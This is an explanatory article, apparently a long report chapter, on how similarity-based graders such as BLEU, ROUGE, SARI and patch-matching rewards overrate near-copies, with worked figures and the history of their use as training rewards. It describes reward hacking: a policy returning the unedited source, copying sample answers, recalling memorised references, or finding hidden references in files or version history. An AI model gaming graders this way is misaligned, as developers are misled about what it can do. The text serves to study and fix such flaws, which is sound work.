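# Copying the reference: how graders that score similarity to an example reward near-copies

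## How similarity graders work and why near-copies score well

A similarity grader is a program that scores an AI system's output by how closely it resembles an example that people already accept as good. This example is usually called the *reference*, or exemplar. It might be a human-written summary, a professional translation, a code fix that a software project adopted, or a picture. The *source* is the input the system works on, such as the article to summarize, the sentence to translate, or the broken file to repair.

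Developers use these graders mostly because they take few resources to run. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced the standard scores for summaries, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of a yearly summarization contest would take over 3,000 hours of human work. Developers could grade code by running tests, but *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) notes that real software takes a lot of resources to run and often comes without an environment to run it in. A similarity grader needs only the two texts. It also gives partial credit. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring tools that the company is now retiring, recommends a score that changes gradually as answers improve, because the training process can then detect which changes matter.

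A similarity grader scores outputs by how closely they match the reference, so the reference itself earns full marks and an output can score well by reproducing it. When the source and the reference are nearly the same text, reproducing the source works almost as well. A *near-copy* is an output that reproduces either text with few or trivial changes. The extreme case is an *unedited copy*, where the system returns the source unchanged.

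### How a score becomes a training signal

Developers can use the same score as a metric, to measure how good a finished model is, or as a reward, to train the model. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers working on metrics and those working on rewards are building the same kind of tool under different names, mostly without reading each other's work. A score that overrates copies makes model rankings misleading when used as a metric, but the problem is more serious when it is used as a reward, because the model learns to copy.

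Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule with some randomness for turning a prompt into an output. The policy writes several outputs, a grader gives each one a number, the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward doesn't include instructions for how to earn it. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

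Wei and colleagues train a policy to fix bugs. Each prompt contains a bug report and the full text of the relevant files. The policy proposes edits, and a script turns them into a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. A badly formatted answer scores −1. Any other answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how similar its patch is to the one the project's own developers merged, which only the grader receives. The policy makes sixteen attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that score higher than the rest of their group.

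Best-of-n selection also favors outputs the grader scores highly, as training against the grader does, but it leaves the model unchanged. It samples n outputs, scores them all, and gives the user the one with the highest score.

### Families of similarity score

The oldest family counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A grader can divide the number of matches by the length of either text:

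n-gram precision = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the output

n-gram recall = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. BLEU, the classic translation score, builds on precision, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, mainly on recall. Lin illustrates the counting with the reference "police killed the gunman". Its three two-word runs are "police killed", "killed the" and "the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each contain one of the three, so both have a recall of 1/3, although one is nearly right and the other reverses who did what. The opposite mistake is just as easy. *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, a survey of tools that review and revise code, notes that a comment can mean the exact opposite of the reference and still score highly if the whole difference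 is one inserted "not". (Its date is 2025, and *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) makes the point about overlap scores generally.)

Edit-based scores ask how much of one sequence survives in the other. Levenshtein distance counts the characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other. The *matching ratio* is the version that matters most below:

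matching ratio = 2M/T

In the ratio 2M/T, M is the number of matching elements, which can be characters, words or whole lines, and T is the combined length of the two sequences. Python's standard *difflib* library finds the longest matching run, then repeats the search on the pieces to its left and right. "abcd" and "bcde" share the run "bcd", so the ratio is 2×3/8 = 0.75. The result can depend on the order of the inputs. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. A related ROUGE score uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. With equal weight on precision and recall, it has the same 2M/T form, and it does give the two police sentences different scores, 0.75 and 0.5.

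Embedding similarity gives up on matching strings. A neural network turns each output into a list of numbers, a vector, and the grader measures the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embedding vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. Paraphrases can therefore score well, which is the measure's appeal, but it loses fine detail. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried several similarity measures for discarding redundant lines of reasoning, and the embedding version performed worst. According to the paper, the likely reason is that developers usually train embedding models to tell topics apart, and two arguments on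 the same topic can differ in one logical step.

Learned metrics replace the fixed formula with a network trained on human quality ratings. COMET, which is widely used for translation, takes the source, the output and the reference and predicts the score a human rater would give. Its predictions track human judgment much better than n-gram counts do, but *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that they can be unreliable on some unusual inputs. An n-gram score gives an empty line zero because it has no overlap with the reference, but COMET gave empty lines an average of 0.335 for English to German, where a real system scored 0.837. Ukrainian sentences submitted as Russian translations scored 0.797, not far below the 0.853 of the actual Russian ones.

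The last family of graders applies to programs with numerical output. The grader runs the candidate program and a trusted one on the same inputs, and checks whether each pair of results agrees within a small tolerance, say one part in a thousand. The candidate program's text doesn't affect the score. Here, copying the reference means obtaining the trusted program's results without doing the computation, for instance by calling that program.

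### Why the reference is the best possible answer

Write s(y, r) for the similarity between an output y and the reference r, and suppose that the score is greatest when the two are identical:

s(y, r) ≤ s(r, r) for every output y

If the reward is only the similarity s(y, r) between an output y and the reference r, no output scores higher than r itself. A policy's expected reward is an average over its outputs, so it cannot exceed s(r, r), and a policy that always returns r reaches that ceiling. Getting better at the task cannot raise the reward further. Copying is therefore optimal, and only a lack of access to r or an added penalty for copies can prevent it.

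Best-of-n selection follows the same logic. If each sample has probability p of being an exact copy, the probability of at least one copy among n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that copies 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one copy in 100 samples. No other sample can outrank an exact copy, so drawing more samples makes a copy more likely to win.

The assumption that s peaks at the reference is true by definition for most of these scores. A text compared with itself has a matching ratio, n-gram precision and n-gram recall of 1, and the angle between its vector and itself is zero. Learned metrics are the exception. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, found that Google's translation metric did not reliably give top marks to a translation identical to the reference, so they added such cases to its training data with a perfect score. Even then, the main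 version ranked the reference above a system's translation in only about 75% of test pairs. Part of this shortfall is defensible, since raters who compare both with the source sometimes judge the machine translation to be better. With a metric like this, copying the reference is still a very good strategy, but it may not be the best one.

The score s(y, r) depends only on the two texts, not on how either was produced. An output identical to r therefore earns the same reward whether the policy worked it out or found r and copied it.

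### Four routes to a near-copy

How a policy could get at a copy depends on the task and on the set-up, and there are four distinct ways.

When the reference is a light edit of the source, as with a bug fix or a retouched photograph, a policy can score well by returning the source unchanged. The source is already a near-copy of the reference, and it is in the prompt, so the policy doesn't need access to the reference. This is the easiest behaviour for training to find. It earns less than the maximum score, but it requires no knowledge of the task.

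Developers often include a sample answer in the prompt to show the format or style they want. If the grader then scores responses by their similarity to that sample, or to one much like it, a model can score well by copying the sample.

A model may recall the reference from its earlier training. Wei and colleagues drew their problems from public GitHub activity between 2015 and August 2024, and they removed every repository that appears in SWE-bench, the test of real software issues on which they later measured the model. Removing those repositories protects the test, but it does not by itself stop a base model already trained on public code from recalling a merged patch that it is rewarded for matching.

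A policy that can run commands or browse may find the hidden reference r in a stray file, in a project's version history, on the web, or in the grading program's memory. In these cases, the designers mistakenly believed they had withheld r.

These four problems need different remedies. Deleting a sample answer from the prompt won't remove a reference stored in version history, and even a perfectly sealed sandbox won't help if a source is 97% identical to the reference.

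When all four are closed, the policy cannot copy the reference, but it can still learn to increase overlap with a text it has never seen. A similarity reward then fails in other ways, which a check for copying would not catch. Gehrmann describes models that learned to produce disfluent strings of likely words because those maximized an overlap score. Low scores may also carry little information. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that textual similarity between a model's patch and the reference tended to give unreliable guidance for training when it fell below 0.5, but does not report the same problem for a similarity score based on meaning. Results can also vary widely between benchmarks. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a similarity reward slightly raised one model's score on one programming benchmark and nearly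 halved it on another.

### A file of 100 lines

Suppose a 100-line file has a bug, and the reference fix rewrites 3 lines. The grader compares whole files line by line using the matching ratio. The unedited file shares 97 lines with the fixed one, and the two files have 200 lines in total, so submitting the file unchanged scores 2×97/200 = 0.97.

A working fix might write those 3 lines differently from the reference and change 5 others, perhaps to rename a variable. The resulting file would share 92 lines with the reference and score 2×92/200 = 0.92, so the grader would rank it below the broken file.

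A gap of 0.05 can have the same effect on training as a much larger one, because common training methods subtract the group's average reward from each output's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If one unedited copy scores 0.97 and three working fixes each score 0.92, the copy ends up at +1.73 and each fix at −0.58. These values would be the same if the fixes had scored 0.50, so training would push the policy towards the copy just as hard.

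Real datasets look much like this. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, included a baseline that returned the buggy code unchanged. On the shorter functions, this baseline repaired nothing but scored 78.06 out of 100 on BLEU, higher than all three trained models in the comparison. On the longer functions it scored 90.91, while the best model scored 91.07 and matched the reference fix exactly in 5.2% of cases. Copying scores poorly when the source and the reference are very different. On translation from Java into C#, the unedited copy scored 18.54, against 79.92 for the best model. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) found the same pattern on another repair task, where the copy scored 90.80 and a trained model, whose needless edits had moved the programs further from their targets, scored 88.67.

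One solution is to score only what changed. In the 100-line example, the reference patch has 6 lines, 3 removed and 3 added. The unedited copy has an empty patch, so it scores 0. The alternative fix removes 8 lines and adds 8. It shares the 3 removals with the reference, so it scores 2×3/22 = 0.27, higher than the copy. Wei and colleagues compare patches this way. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), which trains one model to plant realistic bugs for another to fix, applies the same idea to embeddings. It embeds only the difference between the correct program and the buggy one before taking the cosine, so unchanged code does not raise a bug's score.

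Another fix is to measure progress from the source. If the source needs k₁ edits to become the reference and the output still needs k₂, the score is (k₁ − k₂)/k₁, so an unedited copy of the source gets 0. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* presents this measure, EditProgress, as a way to tell whether a model's output is any closer to the reference than the source was.

The table shows all three scores for the example, with edits counted in whole lines. It also includes an incomplete repair that makes two of the three reference changes but doesn't fix the bug.

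| Output | Whole file, 2M/T | Changed lines only, 2M/T | EditProgress | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference fix | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Two of the three changes | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | No |
| Unedited file | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| A different working fix | 0.92 | 0.27 | −1.67 | Yes |

Both repairs to the grader deal with the unedited copy, but neither makes it measure correctness. The half-finished fix scores higher than the working one in every column. EditProgress even ranks the working fix below making no change, because it penalizes every departure from the reference. A copy of the reference still scores highest in every column, so scoring the changes does nothing about the three routes that lead to r itself.

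### When copying is legitimate

Some tasks have a single correct answer, so a correct output has to match the reference. In mathematics, as Wei and colleagues note, the reward is generally based on an exact match between the model's final answer and the known one. OpenAI suggests a strict string check for answers such as the name of a city or yes or no. In its example of a contact record, the email address must match exactly, but the person's name can be misspelled. In these tasks, the output can't show whether a model cheated, because a model that works out that the answer is 42 and one that reads 42 from the grader's files print the same characters.

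Other tasks require the system to keep part of the source. A summary that quotes a minister has to use the minister's words. A repair should leave the 97 sound lines unchanged. Translators keep names and product codes as they are, and a translation between dialects may leave most of a sentence unchanged. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to Google's metric, which now receives the languages and, where relevant, the dialects involved, partly so that it can recognize when untranslated text is appropriate. A grader that penalized all similarity to the source would mark down correct work in all these cases.

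Copying becomes exploitative when the score rewards similarity that the task did not ask for, or when the policy matches the reference by copying it rather than by solving the problem. Passing tests does not rule this out. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* also tested a baseline that looked up a correct program in the training data and returned it. The baseline necessarily passed every test, but its answers were on average 37.5 edits from the programs they were meant to repair, compared with 10.8 for the real repairs in the dataset. Some answers were completely different programs from the inputs. Such an answer may still help someone who is stuck, but the task was to repair the given program, and outside a test there is no repaired version to copy.

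## 2002 to 2018: overlap scores and the unedited copy

In the early 2000s, developers of translation systems changed them daily and needed to know which changes helped, but a human evaluation could take weeks or months. In 2002 *BLEU*, a paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, proposed an automatic substitute for human judges. The team assumed that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is, so they needed only a collection of good human translations and a formula for closeness.

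### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU starts from n-gram precision, which is easy to inflate by repeating words. If the output is "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of the output occurs in the reference, so single-word precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues cap the credit for each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice, so the capped precision is 2/7.

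They calculate capped precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, adding up the counts over the whole test set, and take the geometric mean of the four results:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. Precision alone favours very short outputs. For example, the output "of the" gets perfect precision against a long reference that contains that phrase.

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

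Here c is the total length of the system's output and r is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length to the output for each sentence. A two-word output against a 16-word reference gets a penalty of e^(−7), or about 0.0009. Recall is the more usual guard against short outputs, but with several references it favours a translation that includes every synonym, so "I always invariably perpetually do" would score higher than "I always do".

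These formulas don't use the source text. This hardly matters for translation from Chinese into English, because an untranslated Chinese sentence shares almost nothing with an English reference and scores close to zero.

To test BLEU, Papineni and colleagues compared three commercial translation programs and two human translators on about 500 sentences from news stories. The programs scored between 0.05 and 0.09, and the people scored 0.19 and 0.26. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated a sample of the translations. BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'. These correlations are very high, but they rest on five data points, with a wide gap between the people and the programs.

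Papineni and colleagues claimed accuracy for their score only when it was averaged over a test set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out over many sentences. They also warned that scores rise with the number of references. One human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

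Papineni and colleagues suggested that BLEU could work for summaries too, and Lin built ROUGE on the same idea. Its basic version, ROUGE-N, measures n-gram recall. With several references, the program scores the summary against each one and keeps the highest score. Lin checked the scores against human judgments from a yearly summarization contest. For 100-word summaries of single articles, the correlation for two-word runs was 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. Correlations were much weaker for 100-word summaries of several articles at once, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 for the version based on the longest common subsequence.

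The contest's judges had scored each summary by how much of one human-written summary it covered. They were also measuring overlap with a reference, so some of their agreement with the overlap scores follows from the design. Recall also doesn't penalize extra words. The contest set target lengths, but without a limit a system could do very well by returning the whole article.

### When the source already resembles the reference

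Researchers used both scores to compare systems during development, and from 2015 they also used them as training rewards. Copies became a problem earlier, when researchers applied BLEU to rewriting within one language.

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the wording. In *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation* (2011), Chen and Dolan explained that researchers could not rely on BLEU to evaluate paraphrases, because the best paraphrasing system by its standard "would be one that simply returns the input".

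Text simplification, or rewriting sentences to make them easier to read, has the same problem. According to *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018), Xu and colleagues argued in 2016 that BLEU gives high scores to sentences close or identical to the input, especially when there are several references. In their experiments, BLEU failed to predict simplicity, though it tracked grammar and the preservation of meaning better than SARI, the alternative they proposed.

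Extra references help the copy because an n-gram needs to match only one of them. Suppose that each writer keeps a given phrase of the source unchanged half the time, independently of the others. With one reference, the copied phrase has a 50% chance of matching. With eight, the chance that at least one writer kept it is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. Even if every reference simplifies the source, nearly all of the copy's phrases will appear in at least one of them.

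Sulem and colleagues compared unedited sentences with careful rewrites by four annotators, who had split long sentences into shorter ones while preserving their meaning. Against eight references, the rewrites scored 73.03 out of 100 on BLEU and the unedited sentences scored 94.63. Human raters saw a much smaller difference. On a five-point scale, they gave the rewrites 4.43 for grammar and 4.70 for preserving meaning, and the unedited sentences 4.80 and 5.00.

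The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLEU, because the writers of those eight references had replaced words but never split sentences. Sulem and colleagues therefore also used the human splits as references to score six systems that specialize in splitting. BLEU still tended to rank the simpler systems lower, with a correlation of −0.70.

They also ranked seven systems that do not split sentences, including the unedited copy. BLEU's correlation with human ratings of simplicity was −0.81 with one reference and −0.59 with eight. When they added the human splits to the comparison, the correlations were −0.60 and −0.42. All four are negative, whereas a good measure of simplicity would correlate positively with the ratings. The samples are small, however, and only the one-reference results are statistically significant at the 5% level.

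Sulem and colleagues ranked the systems by how little they had changed the source, using Levenshtein distance. Among the seven systems without splits, this ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with BLEU's when there was one reference and 0.82 when there were eight, so for these systems BLEU mostly measured how little they had changed the source.

The most extreme score comes from WikiLarge, a standard simplification dataset with eight references for each test sentence. *Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (Kumar, Mou and colleagues, 2020) reports a BLEU of 99.39 for the unedited sentences and 89.03 for the best system in its comparison.

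Real systems did return copies, even when they weren't rewarded for it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification*, tested Moses, a standard translation program, on 120 sentences from Wikipedia. Moses returned 116 of them unchanged and had a BLEU score of 28.28, while an ordinary neural model that copied only 30 scored 25.51. In the human evaluation, where any unchanged sentence got zero, Moses scored 0.02 out of 4 for simplicity and the neural model scored 0.91.

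One likely cause of this copying is the training data. In *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) note that the simplified sentences in WikiLarge are often too close to their sources, or no simpler at all. When they trained their model on all of WikiLarge's sentence pairs instead of a tenth of them, its BLEU rose from 80.06 to 87.09 but its SARI did not improve. They suspect that the data taught the model to copy.

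The table compares the copy's BLEU score with the best alternative in each test.

| Test | References per sentence | Unedited copy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela (Kumar and colleagues) | 1 | 21.30 | 27.22, a system |
| Wikipedia pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 28.19 | 30.44, a system |
| 70 Wikipedia sentences (Sulem and colleagues) | 1 | 59.85 | 43.90, human splits |
| The same 70 sentences (Sulem and colleagues) | 8 | 94.63 | 73.03, human splits |
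| WikiLarge (Kumar and colleagues) | 8 | 99.39 | 89.03, a system |

The unedited copy does worst on Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children. The editors made large changes, and the average reference has 12.75 words, compared with 23.06 for the source. Even on Newsela, the copy scored higher than six of the ten supervised systems that Kumar and colleagues compared.

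### PINC and iBLEU: scoring distance from the source

All of the early corrections bring the source into the calculation. Chen and Dolan did so with a second score, PINC, which stands for Paraphrase In N-gram Changes. It is the share of the output's n-grams that do not occur in the source, averaged over runs of one to four words:

PINC = (1/4) × Σ (1 − n-grams shared with the source ÷ all n-grams in the output), for n = 1 to 4

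One of their systems turned "a bunny is cleaning its paw" into "a rabbit is licking its paw". Two of the six words are new, as are four of the five two-word runs and all of the three- and four-word runs. PINC averages these four proportions, so the sentence scores (0.33 + 0.80 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.78, compared with 0 for an unedited copy.

A string of random words would get a PINC score of 1, so PINC is useful only alongside a check on meaning. Chen and Dolan used BLEU for that and reported the two scores side by side. They didn't want to fix the balance between them, because a writing assistant must not change the meaning of a sentence, while a search engine looking for related terms can allow more change.

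Two people rated 400 of the systems' paraphrases. PINC had a correlation of 0.67 with their ratings of how much the wording had changed, about as high as the raters' agreement with each other. Its correlation with overall quality was only 0.08, since new wording improves a paraphrase only if the meaning is preserved. Among paraphrases with a BLEU score above 90, that correlation rose to 0.44.

The best single score Chen and Dolan found multiplies PINC by an S-shaped function of BLEU, which treats preserved meaning as close to a yes-or-no question. PINC acts as a *novelty factor*, a multiplier that shrinks the score as the output gets closer to the source. The combined score had a correlation of 0.35 with overall quality, against 0.32 for a simple average. The 0.35 is probably slightly inflated, since they already had the human ratings when they chose the shape of the curve.

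They also collected references differently, paying people to watch a short video and describe the main event instead of rewording a sentence. Descriptions of the same video served as paraphrases of one another, and no writer had seen anyone else's wording. The descriptions had an average PINC of 78.75 out of 100, compared with 70.08 when people paraphrased a sentence directly. With such references, a near-copy gets a lower overlap score even before any penalty applies, but the method works only for things that can be filmed. Chen and Dolan acknowledge that a video can't easily show, for example, someone reducing the deficit.

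In 2012 Sun and Zhou put both comparisons into one number, iBLEU. As Zhang and colleagues give the formula:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, source)

The weight α sets how much matching the reference counts relative to avoiding the source. For example, an unedited copy might have a BLEU of 0.60 against the reference and 1.0 against the source, while a good paraphrase might have 0.45 and 0.40.

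| α | Unedited copy | Paraphrase | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44 | 0.405 − 0.04 = 0.365 | Copy |
| 0.8 | 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28 | 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.315 − 0.12 = 0.195 | Paraphrase |

The copy gains 0.15 on the reference and loses 0.60 on the source, so it gets the higher score when 0.15α > 0.60(1 − α). This holds for any α above 0.8, including the 0.9 that Sun and Zhou suggested.

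With α = 0.9, iBLEU scored the unedited copy below Zhang and colleagues' best model, at 15.37 against 20.26. Their references differed a lot from the sources, so the copy's BLEU was only 28.19. The same α would not have put the copy below the human splits. With eight references, the unedited sentences would have an iBLEU of about 75, while the splits could not get more than 66 even if they had no words in common with the source. When Sulem and colleagues tested iBLEU with eight references, its correlations with all four of their human ratings were identical to BLEU's.

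Lowering α further also lowers the score of the good paraphrase in the example. At α = 0.5 it scores 0.025, while a sentence that shares no words with either text scores 0. Below about 0.47, the unrelated sentence scores higher than the paraphrase.

### SARI: scoring the edits

Xu and colleagues took a different approach in 2016 with SARI. It compares the output with both the source and the references, and asks whether the system made the same edits as the human writers. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the average of three scores:

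SARI = (F_add + F_keep + F_delete)/3

Each F is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For additions, P is the share of the system's added n-grams that the references also added, and R is the share of the references' added n-grams that the system also added. The other two scores use the same definitions for n-grams kept and deleted.

An unedited copy adds and deletes nothing. If it earns no credit for either operation, its SARI score cannot exceed 33.3 out of 100, however much of the source the references kept. On WikiLarge, the copy scored 27.87, the lowest SARI in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, although BLEU had ranked it first. The best system scored 41.87.

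In the tests by Sulem and colleagues, SARI correlated better than BLEU with simplicity but worse with grammar and preserved meaning. Among the seven systems without splits, SARI's correlation was 0.52 with simplicity, −0.64 with grammar and −0.86 with preserved meaning. The 0.52 is not statistically significant in so small a group. Cautious systems make few mistakes, so a score that penalizes caution tends to rank systems that make more mistakes higher.

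A system tuned on SARI can still copy most of its input. One such system in Zhang and colleagues' test returned 99 of 120 sentences unchanged.

### Heavy deletion and the rules for choosing a model

When the references are much shorter than the sources, as on Newsela, a system can raise its SARI score by deleting words. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that only removes words occurring 250 times or fewer in the simple half of the training data. It scored 28.39, while Dress, a neural system trained by reinforcement learning, scored 27.37.

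EntPar, another trained system, had the highest SARI score, 33.22. It cut sentences from an average of 23 words to fewer than 8. Its deletion score was 89.32 and its addition score was 2.42. Human raters gave it the lowest mark of any system for preserving meaning, 1.92 out of 5, and counted about one piece of false information for every two sentences.

(SARI figures for Newsela are not comparable between papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the original program works only for WikiLarge's eight references, and that several groups had wrongly run it on Newsela's single one. Hybrid, an older system, has a SARI of 28.61 in Kumar and colleagues' table and 35.09 in theirs.)

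Weaknesses like this affect which models people end up using. Training produces many versions of a model, and developers usually keep the version with the best score on a validation set. This is best-of-n selection applied to models instead of outputs, and it favours whatever the score overrates. Kumar and colleagues tuned the same system in two ways, once for SARI alone and once for the geometric mean of SARI and BLEU:

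| Tuned for | SARI | BLEU | Words per sentence | Meaning | Simplicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | 30.44 | 17.36 | 9.61 | 2.58 | 3.21 | 3.33 |
| SARI and BLEU | 27.11 | 26.21 | 12.81 | 2.97 | 3.09 | 3.78 |

The last three columns are human ratings out of 5, from three volunteers who read 30 sentences. Tuning for SARI alone produced slightly simpler sentences that lost more of the meaning and read less well.

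Taking the geometric mean of SARI and BLEU worked on Newsela because the unedited copy scores badly there on SARI and only moderately on BLEU. Kumar and colleagues didn't use the mean on WikiLarge, where the copy's BLEU is almost perfect. By their figures, the copy would have scored 52.6 there, higher than the 51.3 for their own system with all four editing operations.

Zhao and colleagues instead set a minimum BLEU score. They chose models mainly by SARI but ignored any version that scored below 20 BLEU on Newsela or 70 on WikiLarge, adapting a rule that Vu and colleagues had used in 2018. They did this because "SARI rewards deletion", so an ungrammatical or irrelevant output can still score well. One model in their comparison, trained on a tenth of the Newsela pairs, had a BLEU of 2.34 but a SARI of 34.16, slightly higher than the 34.01 of UNTS, a working system with a BLEU of 19.26.

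A BLEU floor excludes gibberish but not copies. On the test sets, the unedited sentences score above both floors, with 21.30 on Newsela and 99.39 on WikiLarge. Good rewrites may pass by a smaller margin. Sulem and colleagues' human splits scored 75.68 across their full set of 359 sentences, not far above the WikiLarge floor. In this arrangement, only SARI can guard against copying.

Surya, Mishra and colleagues (2018) observed in *Unsupervised Neural Text Simplification* that outputs with few changes can still have high SARI and BLEU scores. In their tests, LIGHTLS, a program that swaps individual words for simpler ones, had a SARI of 34.96, and their own system, UNTS, had 33.80. Yet human raters judged only 6% of LIGHTLS's outputs to be simpler than the source, compared with 47% for UNTS.

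Surya and colleagues therefore added an early form of *novelty threshold*, a limit on how close an output can be to its source before it loses credit. They applied it to whole models, ruling out any whose outputs were not shorter than their sources by a minimum number of words on average. LIGHTLS would fail, because its outputs averaged 0.02 words longer than the sources.

But length is a poor measure of change. SBMT, a system that draws on a large database of paraphrases, made sentences 0.84 words longer on average and would fail the same test. Yet it had the highest SARI in the comparison, and raters found 53% of its outputs simpler, more than for UNTS. Requiring a minimum reduction in length also encourages developers to favour deletion, which SARI already overrates. Surya and colleagues used both the numbers and their own reading of the outputs to pick a model.

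## 2015 to 2022: overlap scores become training rewards

From 2015, researchers in translation and summarization trained models directly on BLEU and ROUGE, adjusting them at each step to raise the score. This optimizes for the score more strongly than picking the best of several finished models.

Their reason was a mismatch between training and testing. The usual method shows a model the source and the first few words of the reference, and raises the probability of the reference's next word. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two problems with this. The first, which the paper called exposure bias, is that the model always continues a correct text during training but continues its own text in use, so one early mistake can lead to more. The second is that the training loss scores one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE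 score the whole output.

An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the reference's next word as the target. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next target is the reference's fifth word, "walk", so the model learns to write it twice.

Researchers could not replace the loss with BLEU directly. Ordinary training relies on measuring how the loss responds to a tiny change in the model, but BLEU stays the same until a word in the output changes, then jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of a finished output.

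### How reinforcement learning raises a BLEU score

Ranzato and colleagues built on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The model writes a complete output, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward, R. Training then subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the reward to expect at that point, and adjusts the model's internal score for every word in the vocabulary, in proportion to:

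chosen word: (R − b) × (1 − p)

any other word: −(R − b) × p

Here p is the probability the model gave the word. Suppose an output gets a BLEU of 0.5 against a baseline of 0.3, and one of its words had a probability of 0.2. That word's score moves up by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 units, and a rival word with a probability of 0.5 moves down by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the output had scored 0.1, both scores would move the other way. Every word in the output gets the same R, including the words that matched nothing.

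This works only if the model sometimes writes something good. With 10,000 words to choose from at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start. Their solution, MIXER, first trains the model with the usual loss. It then applies the reward to only the last two or three words of each output, keeping the usual loss for the rest, and gradually extends the rewarded part until it covers the whole output.

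MIXER raised ROUGE-2, the recall of two-word runs, from 13.01 to 16.22 on a headline-writing task. It also raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. A gain on one of these automatic scores did not always carry over to another. On the headlines, the model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU of 5.80, lower than the 8.16 of the model with no reward training. The model trained on BLEU instead scored 9.32. A general improvement in the headlines should have raised both scores.

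### What human raters made of the gains

Google tested the method on a much larger translation system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU counts matching runs of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two, so an output cannot gain by being very short or very long. The team drew 15 outputs per sentence, subtracted their average reward from each output's reward, and added a small amount of the usual loss to stabilize training.

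On English to French, a combination of eight models rose from 40.35 to 41.16 BLEU. Human raters who were fluent in both languages then scored 500 translations from 0 to 6:

| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural models before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural models after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

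Between the older system and the first neural one, the human score rose by 0.59 while BLEU rose by 3.35. At that rate, the further 0.81 BLEU points from reward training would have raised the human score by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. Google's team suggested that the sample might be too small, that raters might not notice so slight a change, or that BLEU might not match what people see as quality. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

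Part of the BLEU gain was also possible without reward training. Two adjustments to the search for the best translation, one for length and one for covering the whole source, raised the ordinary model from 30.3 to 31.4 on development data, but the reward-trained model only from 32.0 to 32.2. This reduced the advantage of reward training from 1.7 points to 0.8, probably because the reward-trained model had already learned not to leave out parts of the source.

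In summarization, raters found that training on an overlap score made the output clearly worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reward was ROUGE-L, the score based on the longest common subsequence. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing its most probable word. Training favoured the sampled summary only if it scored higher than the second, which served as the baseline.

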